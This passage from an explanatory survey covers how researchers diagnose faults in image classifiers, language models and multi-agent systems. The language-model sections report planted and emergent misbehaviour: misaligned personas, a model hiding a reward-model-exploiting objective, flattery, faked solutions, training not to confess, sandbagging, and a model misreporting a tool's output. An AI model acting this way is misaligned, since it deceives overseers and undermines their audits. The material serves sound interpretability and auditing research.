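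Researchers can also expose a shortcut without a heat map. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the drain instead. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two X-ray collections fell when the researchers left out images with drains. This test requires someone to suspect that the model relies on drains and to know which images contain one.

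Other shortcuts may not show up on a heat map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that a model can use the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment. These are properties of the whole image, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight. Heat maps also can't separate two properties of the same place. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), a classifier for big noses and another for pointy noses produced nearly identical maps, both centred on the nose.

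### Planting faults on purpose

Cases like these show that attributions can reveal a fault, but not how often they miss one. Researchers can find out by planting a fault and checking whether an attribution reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this with four faults and 15 attribution methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They compared heat maps using a similarity index that equals 1 when two images are identical.

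To make the background misleading, the researchers placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds well enough to tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal. The researchers then compared each attribution method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of a gradient method scored below 0.08. On a more lenient comparison, based partly on each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

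**Wrong labels.** The researchers reversed 10% of the training labels. They then compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a model trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would not help an engineer find the bad labels. Psi, the tool by Chakarov and colleagues, is better suited to this fault because it looks for influential training records.

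A software bug can reset part of a trained network to random values. The researchers imitated this one layer at a time, starting with the layers nearest the output. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, gave almost the same map as before, so their maps can't reflect what those layers had learned.

To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits and compared its attribution maps with those of a model trained on clothing. For the plain gradient, the maps had a similarity of 0.70, but the two models' rankings of the pixels had almost no correlation. Two maps can therefore look alike to an engineer even when their underlying values differ.

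Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model. They gave low ratings to the models with wrong labels, scrambled weights or unfamiliar inputs, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

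Participants were less certain about the model that relied on backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar, and might behave differently in a field they don't know. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a similar result from a simulation in which a neural network replaced the participants and detected a planted fault with over 95% accuracy from the predictions alone. But predictions are useful only for faults that produce visibly wrong answers, and a model that relies on backgrounds can get every test picture right.

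### Faults that nobody has named

Every participant in the 2020 study saw heat maps, so the study doesn't show how people would have rated the models without them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) adds that comparison. It also considers a more realistic problem, in which an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag.

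The researchers planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to an image from another class changed the prediction to the class trained with that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

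When an image contained the tag, heat maps from the faulty models highlighted it, but so did heat maps from sound models that ignored the tag. For hand X-rays, the plain gradient's similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 with the faulty model and 0.56 with the sound one. For dogs, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76. An engineer who trusted such a map could spend time repairing a sound model.

When an image had no tag, the map could not highlight one, but the faulty and sound models' maps of untagged hand X-rays still differed quite a lot. With three of the four methods, their similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. Someone with both models might notice that they differed, but not how. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and sound models, and argues that some explanations may be able to detect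 unknown spurious correlations. But an engineer who had a sound model would probably use it instead of the faulty one.

None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. The other ranks the training examples by their influence on an output.

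Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
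| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation significantly lowered the faulty model's rating, from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the training examples lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. A warning alone didn't help, since people who had one gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the sound one.

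### A heat map that contains the answer

Perhaps heat maps fail because current methods produce bad ones. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with an *oracle*, an artificial map drawn by simple rules to point to the right answer. They recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest into seven groups of about six. One group saw no maps. The others saw oracle maps or maps from one of two real methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, either on 32 practice examples only or on the test questions as well.

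In one task, participants decided which of two models for detecting trains and buses was more likely to be right about each of 12 images. The better model had learned from correct labels, while the other had learned from data that labelled cars, vans and trucks as the target, so it was really a car detector. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

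| Maps shown | Choosing the model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No difference from the group without maps was statistically significant. In the model-choice test, the oracle maps revealed the answer to every question, yet people who saw them were right only about three-quarters of the time. They interpreted the maps in very different ways. One participant wrote that a model was looking for "long horizontal smears".

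With so few people in each group, the margin of error is around 10 points, so a real gain of 8 points could easily go undetected. The results for SmoothGrad range from 80.0% to 48.9% depending on when people saw the maps, which also suggests a lot of noise. The study therefore gives no evidence that heat maps help, but it can't rule out a benefit.

Im and colleagues report that the oracle was the only explanation that helped people describe the models more accurately, and it did so only in the first task. About 42% of those who saw the oracle mentioned that one model gave false alarms for cars, compared with 17% of those who saw no maps and 13% of those who saw real ones. In the second task, the model never changed its prediction for an image that it had already classified as containing no train or bus. Without maps, 83% of people noticed this simple rule, compared with 33% with the oracle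 and 13% with real maps.

One possible reason is that people who had a map for every question read each map separately, while those who had maps only for practice looked for similar examples more often. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes related experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who received uninformative explanations did worse than those who received none.

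### A tool that practitioners could query

*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to decide whether a classifier of ten bird species was ready for use and, if not, what to fix. They had planted several faults through their choice of training pictures. For example, every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and the pine grosbeaks were mostly red males, so the model confused the yellow females with goldfinches.

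The practitioners worked with an interactive tool. Besides heat maps, it showed how often the model confused each pair of species and let users compare correct and incorrect cases side by side. Online workers had described in words what the heat maps highlighted, so the tool could also list the features behind the model's answers, such as "cactus" or "water". Users could search for a feature and see which predictions it appeared with. A reference page described what an expert would look for in each species.

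Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. Balayn and colleagues gave one point for a bug with a suitable remedy and half a point for a bug alone, and the average score was 3.5. Some remedies were quite specific, such as treating male and female pine grosbeaks as separate classes. People with little experience of image models tended to find fewer bugs, and some didn't know where to start. Three experienced practitioners also found fewer than two bugs, because they did not want to debug by examining features.

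The tool also misled some participants. One looked at a few pictures, decided the model relied too much on colour for most species, and then took further pictures as confirmation without checking which colours or species were involved. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Others assumed the highlighted features must be good if the model was right about a bird. Only two people asked how the heat maps were computed.

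Most participants also overlooked faults behind correct answers until the researchers prompted them. Explanations are supposed to reveal such faults. For example, a model that recognizes hooded mergansers by the water around them does well as long as the test pictures contain water.

Balayn and colleagues wanted to learn how people would use explanations, and did not compare the tool with a version without them. The practitioners might have found many of the same bugs from the pictures and the confusion table alone.

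### Suspicion, comparison and queries

What people knew besides the heat map may help explain why these results differ. DeGrave and colleagues already suspected the data sources, and the practitioners who examined the bird classifier knew they were supposed to look for problems. But suspicion was not enough in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, where people with a warning and a heat map still gave the faulty model a median rating of 3. TCAV may have done better because it gave a direct result for the named signal, whereas people using a heat map had to judge whether a highlighted patch mattered.

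Comparison also seems to help. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the tag because a second model's maps were different. The bird tool let people compare many pictures, but one fault caused only a single error, a goldfinch misclassified as a woodpecker. With nothing to compare it to, people struggled, and only two proposed a plausible cause. Yet the maps did not clearly help the participants in Im and colleagues' study, even though they had two models and 32 practice examples.

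Queries let people test a guess, which turns a hypothesis into a diagnosis in Zeller's sense. Lapuschkin and colleagues, and DeGrave and colleagues, tested their guesses by editing images and rerunning the model. Participants in the rating studies could only look at what the researchers showed them. But only half of the practitioners in the bird study used the search function, so it can't explain all of their success.

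The studies also measured different things. An engineer may be able to name a fault but not predict the model's answer for a particular image, as Im and colleagues' participants showed when they described the car detector. A fairer test of the bird tool would give some practitioners the same pictures, reference page and search function without the explanations, and would deduct points for reporting bugs that don't exist.

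### Newer methods

The experiments from 2020 to 2023 mostly used image classifiers and explanation methods from the 2010s. More recent work often replaces heat maps with *concepts*, features of a model's internals that people can recognize and name. It aims to correct the model as well as diagnose it.

In explanation-based human debugging, people mark what is wrong with an explanation, and developers use those marks to repair the model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes a user study of this kind, in which participants looked at the concepts that two image classifiers relied on and marked the irrelevant ones for removal. The instructions warned them about spurious correlations and gave the example of a model that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them. For one of the classifiers, the researchers had also added possibly spurious concepts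 to the list. These conditions are similar to those in which TCAV worked, because participants knew what kind of fault to look for and could see the concepts that might be at fault.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined a classifier that associates graffiti with freight cars. The researchers found the internal feature responsible and switched it off. Across the classes they tested, this kind of change reduced the model's reliance on spurious features with little loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a highlighted image patch, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. But they chose seven classes already reported to have spurious correlations, so they knew in advance which classes to check.

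Most earlier methods depend on human inspection, which doesn't scale to large models. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to find faults without anyone having to suspect them first. Its method maps how concepts inside a model depend on one another and automatically flags those that the model relies on but that rarely occur with the relevant object in unbiased data. The paper gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds.

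Concept methods can introduce errors of their own. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) sorted explanations of several models' behaviour into plausible, partly plausible and implausible. The model VGG had the lowest share of plausible explanations. The paper notes that this may be due to the step that translates VGG's internals into concepts rather than to how VGG makes its decisions, so an engineer who retrained VGG in response might be fixing the wrong component.

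Even with a perfect list of concepts, someone would still have to decide which ones are faults. Balayn and colleagues argue against automating this decision, using the example of a gila woodpecker on a cactus. The bird often perches on cacti, so a cactus is reasonable evidence of one in a desert but misleading in a zoo.

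## Looking inside language models for the cause of a fault

Researchers had to find an image classifier's graffiti feature before they could switch it off. Finding a feature is harder in a language model because the model deals with every subject people write about. Each of its activations is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which correspond to anything a person could name. Engineers therefore translate activations into features, look for the features behind a bad output, and change them to see whether the output changes.

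### From activations to features

The usual translator is a *sparse autoencoder*, a simple neural network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its two formulas:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f is a longer list with the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Training adjusts W and b to make the autoencoder rebuild x accurately while using few features at a time, typically under 1% of them. In the autoencoder that Kim and colleagues studied, x has 3,584 numbers and f has 16,384.

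Each column of W_dec is the *direction* of one feature, the pattern it adds to the activation. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and one feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 5 for that feature and 0 for all others rebuilds the activation exactly.

Features come without names, so someone has to name them by reading passages of text in which they are active. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is probably about mathematics, while one that responds to "freind" and "recieve" is probably about spelling mistakes. There are too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers usually have language models write the explanations.

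In *steering*, an engineer changes a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, or subtracting one, and then running the rest of the network.

### From a bad answer to a feature

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model at OpenAI that had received extra training on inaccurate health information and had begun to give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. They used prompts that sometimes produced harmful answers and sometimes acceptable ones, and collected 35 pairs with one answer of each kind. Lipton's rule for contrasts suits such pairs well, because both answers have the same history until the model starts writing.

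OpenAI's autoencoders typically have two million features, too many to test one at a time. The researchers instead estimated the effect of each feature i at each token of the prompt:

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, a is the activation, and ā is the average activation over many prompts, so the last factor is how much stronger the feature is than usual. g is the gradient of the loss, and the loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. The product estimates how much resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss.

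Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss of the harmful answer by 0.2. Then δ for the harmful answer is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, setting the feature to its average would cut that probability to about 55% of its value, because e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55. If δ for the acceptable answer is 0.15, the difference between the two is 0.45. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged such differences over tokens and pairs, and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

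They then tested each of the 100 features by steering. They weakened it in the faulty model, much as Yaacov and colleagues removed obstacles from a crash scene, and strengthened it in a separate model that behaved well. GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of the features made misaligned answers rarer in the faulty model or more common in the well-behaved one. The feature with the largest effect was most active in heated political writing, and the researchers called it "provocative". Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53%. The same feature ranked first in their other case, in which a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

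In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the unusual strength of this feature is an error, and the fault is the inaccurate health data. The researchers knew about the data from the start. An engineer who didn't would have learned from the feature what kind of text the model was drawing on, but not which training records to remove.

The estimate δ can also miss important features because it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant. It fails where the output has levelled off, as in the horse photograph whose score stayed at 1 when the tag faded slightly. Other ways of shortlisting features also miss important ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined a score that reads features only at the final position of a text. The score was often near zero for features whose removal had an effect, almost always because the feature was never active at that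 position. Where the score and the effect had the same sign, the score was typically 7.5 to 11 times too large. Engineers therefore still need to change the shortlisted features and observe the results.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If an earlier version of the model behaved well, an engineer can look for what training changed, just as the car's engineer compared Monday's drive with Tuesday's. Researchers call this *model diffing*.

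OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to give wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When the retrained model was asked for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank, whereas the original model had suggested freelance work.

The researchers used an autoencoder to compare activations before and after this training. One feature grew much stronger after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. They called it the "misaligned persona" feature because it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original model, the model gave harmful answers. Weakening it in the retrained models made such answers less common. They almost disappeared in a model that had learned to write insecure code, but decreased less in one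 that had learned to give bad legal information.

Steering hard enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent, and OpenAI describes steering as a "blunt instrument". Further training was a cleaner repair, and 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's measured misalignment to 0%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the peer-reviewed version of this work, gives the number needed as a few hundred. But anyone who knew that insecure code had caused the problem could have tried secure code without using an autoencoder. The feature may be more useful as an early warning during training, which OpenAI also proposes.

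The features that differ most between a faulty model and a sound one are not necessarily the ones that cause a failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also shortlisted the 100 features that differed most, and found that fewer of them could steer the model's behaviour than of the 100 they had chosen by attribution. They expect shortlisting by difference to work even less well when training teaches a model many things at once.

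Training can also weaken features that kept a model well behaved. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined 1,000 features from the other end of the ranking and found several that realigned the faulty models when strengthened. Weakening many of the most effective ones in the original model caused only limited misbehavior. Strengthening a feature can therefore repair a model even if the loss of that feature alone would not have caused the fault.

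### A hidden objective planted for auditors

In these cases, the researchers knew what had gone wrong in training. But in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing what its designers had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the planted objective, which concerned *reward models*, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The designers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up Oxford paper, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further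 training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. A strange recipe was therefore a symptom, and the root cause was that the model pursued whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead gave the model to AI agents with different sets of tools. One tool was a *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original.

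Agents with this tool could find the root cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on text without the planted documents did not reliably help. It revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the concept of reward-model bias that connected them. In an earlier experiment, agents succeeded only with a sparse autoencoder that had been trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders may work here mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

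Ordinary search worked well when agents had only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the planted documents. They did worse when they also had the data from later stages, apparently because they expected misalignment to come from later training and searched mainly there.

The result for natural language autoencoders has caveats. The tool started as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly learned from the planted documents. Reward models did not appear in the output of a version that read a later layer of the network. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favoured internal tools.

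### Internal tools against questioning

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and faked solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

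An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Besides ordinary conversation, the agent could force the first words of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's next message or continue plain text outside the chat format. In some runs, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for these three techniques.

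| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and forced first words, with helper | 51.6% |
| Conversation and user messages, with helper | 53.2% |
| Conversation and plain text, with helper | 58.0% |

Without the helper, the tricks made almost no difference. Internal tools did best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

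Tools for looking inside the model did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and so led the agent to ask better questions. But forcing the model's first words, with the helper, worked in 15 of 16 runs.

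Part of the problem is that the agent does not always use the evidence its tools find. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder revealed a feature about the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty also created false leads, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues call the gap between finding evidence and using it the *tool-to-agent gap*, and think it may narrow as agents improve.

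Questioning doesn't always work either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, since narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

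### Faults that nobody planted

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated several unplanned faults by examining the model's internals. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model answered in Russian. The mention of vodka was probably not the cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a feature related to Russia became active at the word "next", before vodka was mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and still got an answer in Russian.

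The researchers began to suspect that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, so that the model learned to look for hints of a user's native language. The internal analysis had given them something specific to search for, and they later found such data. Anthropic says in a summary that this data caused the switching. But the published case study ends with the discovery and does not report that anyone removed the data, retrained the model and saw the switching stop. By Zeller's standard, the explanation is still a hypothesis, although a well-supported one.

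Another fault was that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what an external tool had returned. In one test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model might be lying.

To find out, Anthropic traced how features influenced one another and the answer. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this result outweighed the tool's 492. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive, though it seemed to register the discrepancy afterwards. An engineer would try to make the model give more weight to tool results, but neither published account describes a repair. In a larger system, this behaviour could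 hide a fault in another component, because users would get the right answer and nobody would learn that the tool was broken.

Researchers sometimes had a hypothesis about the cause before they looked inside the model. On one problem, Opus 4.6 kept calculating 24 in its reasoning but answering 48. Researchers suspected that it had memorized maths problems with wrong answers, and then used a natural language autoencoder to investigate.

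Such descriptions need checking because they often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

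### Faults in the diagnostic tool

The explanations of sparse autoencoder features can also be wrong, and the cause may lie in any of several components. The autoencoder produces the features, and a language model, the *explainer*, reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation. Another program then scores how well the explanation distinguishes those passages from others. A low score may result from a bad explanation or from a feature with no clear meaning, so engineers face the same problem as with the hospital's low sepsis score.

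Kim and colleagues designed DECODE, an interactive visual tool, to distinguish between these possibilities. The user first compares similar features to see whether they divide a concept arbitrarily, then checks whether each remaining feature's explanations fit the passages. If they don't, the user decides which component is at fault.

| Diagnosis | What is wrong | Component at fault |
|---|---|---|
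| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no common pattern | Autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainer |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic or tone | Explainer |
| Well explained | Nothing | None |

One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The explanation of each feature was accurate on its own, so the fault appeared only when an expert read the two together. An engineer who switched off the "sta" feature to stop a model reacting to that prefix would miss "state", one of the most common words that begin with it.

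Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with DECODE. They made between 138 and 168 judgments by hand, and a classifier extended these to all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B. In their results, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. More than four-fifths of the rest were noisy, a fault in the autoencoder that better instructions for the explainer would not fix.

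To check these diagnoses, one of the paper's authors labelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight and is 1 for a perfect match. The three experts' results scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than a method that used only automatic scores, which scored 0.36. The experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels that the classifier produced by extending those judgments scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier is therefore a weak component of DECODE, although the 233 features were harder than average because DECODE directs experts to ambiguous cases.

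Combining the three experts' results raised the score to 0.62. But at least one expert had judged each of these 233 features by hand, so this score is weak evidence about the other 16,151. Kim and colleagues accept that the diagnosis of any single feature is unreliable, especially when the choice is between missed syntax and missed context. The finding that noisy features are the main problem has better support. Among the features they judged by hand, each expert found 16 to 25 noisy ones and only 5 to 9 with explainer faults. The method based on automatic scores had missed most of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained.

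The order in which the experts saw the evidence also mattered. One expert read what the explainers agreed on before reading the passages, and later reversed three judgments. The two who read the passages first did not have this problem. One of them wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded as its explanation predicted, which DECODE did not allow.

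## Diagnosing agent systems from their traces

Looking inside a model is useful once an engineer knows which of its outputs to explain. *Agents*, language models that choose their own next steps and use tools, can produce more than a hundred outputs in one task, and several agents often share the work. To find the fault behind a wrong final answer, engineers usually start with the trace, the record of the agents' messages, tool calls and results.

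### How agents share a task

Microsoft's Magentic-One has five agents. An *orchestrator* plans the task and gives subtasks to specialists, including one that browses the web and one that reads local files. Captain-Agent, another research system, assembles a new team for each task. In both systems only one agent acts at a time, so a trace is a numbered list of steps, each labeled with an agent's name.

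Suppose a team has to work out by what percentage a museum's visitor numbers grew from 2023 to 2024. The true figures are 4.0 million and 5.0 million, so the correct answer is 25%.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for both years' figures |
| 2 | Search agent | Returns 4.0 million for 2023 and 4.4 million for 2024, but the second number is an old forecast |
| 3 | Analyst | Calculates growth of 10% |
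| 4 | Checker | Has the job of comparing the figures with their sources, but approves them |
| 5 | Writer | Drafts an answer from the approved result |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Submits "10%" |

The analyst's arithmetic is correct, so step 3 produces a wrong output without causing the error. The writer receives only "10%" and cannot see the forecast. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes how a made-up fact, a misrouted message or a wrong tool call can pass through several rounds in this way and obscure the original cause.

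*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a real case much like the museum's. Several agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident number without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, the agents criticized one another's views until the minority abandoned its correct view. An engineer looking for one bad retrieval would not have found that failure, because it came from the exchange between agents.

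### Two definitions of the step to blame

Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step *failure attribution*, and they disagree about which step is responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the **earliest decisive error**, the first mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

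Here τ is the original run, Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that would result if someone corrected step t and the later steps adjusted to the correction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the **point of no return**, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the same notation, with τ≤t for the run up to step t and ⊕ for joining a continuation τ′ to it:

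t* = min { t : Z(τ≤t ⊕ τ′) = 1 for every possible τ′ }

In the museum case, correcting step 2 would give the analyst the right figure, and the team would answer 25%. Correcting step 4 would also work if the checker's objection led to a new search. Both steps are therefore decisive errors, and step 2 is the earlier one, so the search agent is to blame under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But failure became certain only at step 4, because the checker could still have caught the forecast and no later agent looks at the sources. The checker is therefore to blame under Chen and colleagues' definition.

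Both steps are actual causes in Halpern's sense, so the dispute is about which cause to name. An engineer who wants fewer wrong figures to enter the system should start with the search agent. An engineer who accepts that web searches sometimes go wrong and has built a safeguard for that reason needs to know why the safeguard failed.

The point of no return depends on each agent's job. If nobody had told the checker to compare figures with their sources, no later agent would have had the task of catching the forecast, and the blame would move back to step 2. Taken literally, the formula can also place the point of no return too late, because language models choose their words partly at random. If the writer might look up the museum's figures unprompted on one run in a thousand, failure would not be inevitable until the orchestrator submitted the answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this in practice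 by considering which agents are responsible for checking and correcting mistakes.

The earliest decisive error has a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing unrelated later mistakes, almost any early mistake will look decisive. If it doesn't, some failures have no decisive error, because two independent mistakes can each be enough to make the answer wrong. Correcting only one of them doesn't prevent the failure, as with the car that had both a loose cable and a badly trained model. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

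### How researchers collected and labelled failures

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for the task, and Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, which records more of each run. Two other collections have different purposes. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), sorts failures by type. TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires finding every error in a trace, decisive or not.

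| Collection | Material | Labellers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Three experts on AI agents | Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion |
| MAST | 1,642 runs | Experts, then a language model | Kappa of 0.88 between experts |
| TRAIL | 148 runs with 841 errors | Four people with software and log-debugging experience | Described as high, on a separate set of 63 runs |
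| TraceElephant | 220 failed runs | Three people who had built and debugged such systems | Alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step |

Kappa and alpha are both 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The TraceElephant figures come from the labellers' independent first round, before they discussed the uncertain cases. They show that even experienced people with complete traces often choose different steps, so some of the model answers marked wrong on these benchmarks will be defensible.

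Who&When includes 126 runs from teams that Captain-Agent assembled and 58 from Magentic-One. The tasks were questions that required web searches and several steps of reasoning. Labelling took the three experts about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. They sometimes had to visit the websites in an agent's browsing history to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

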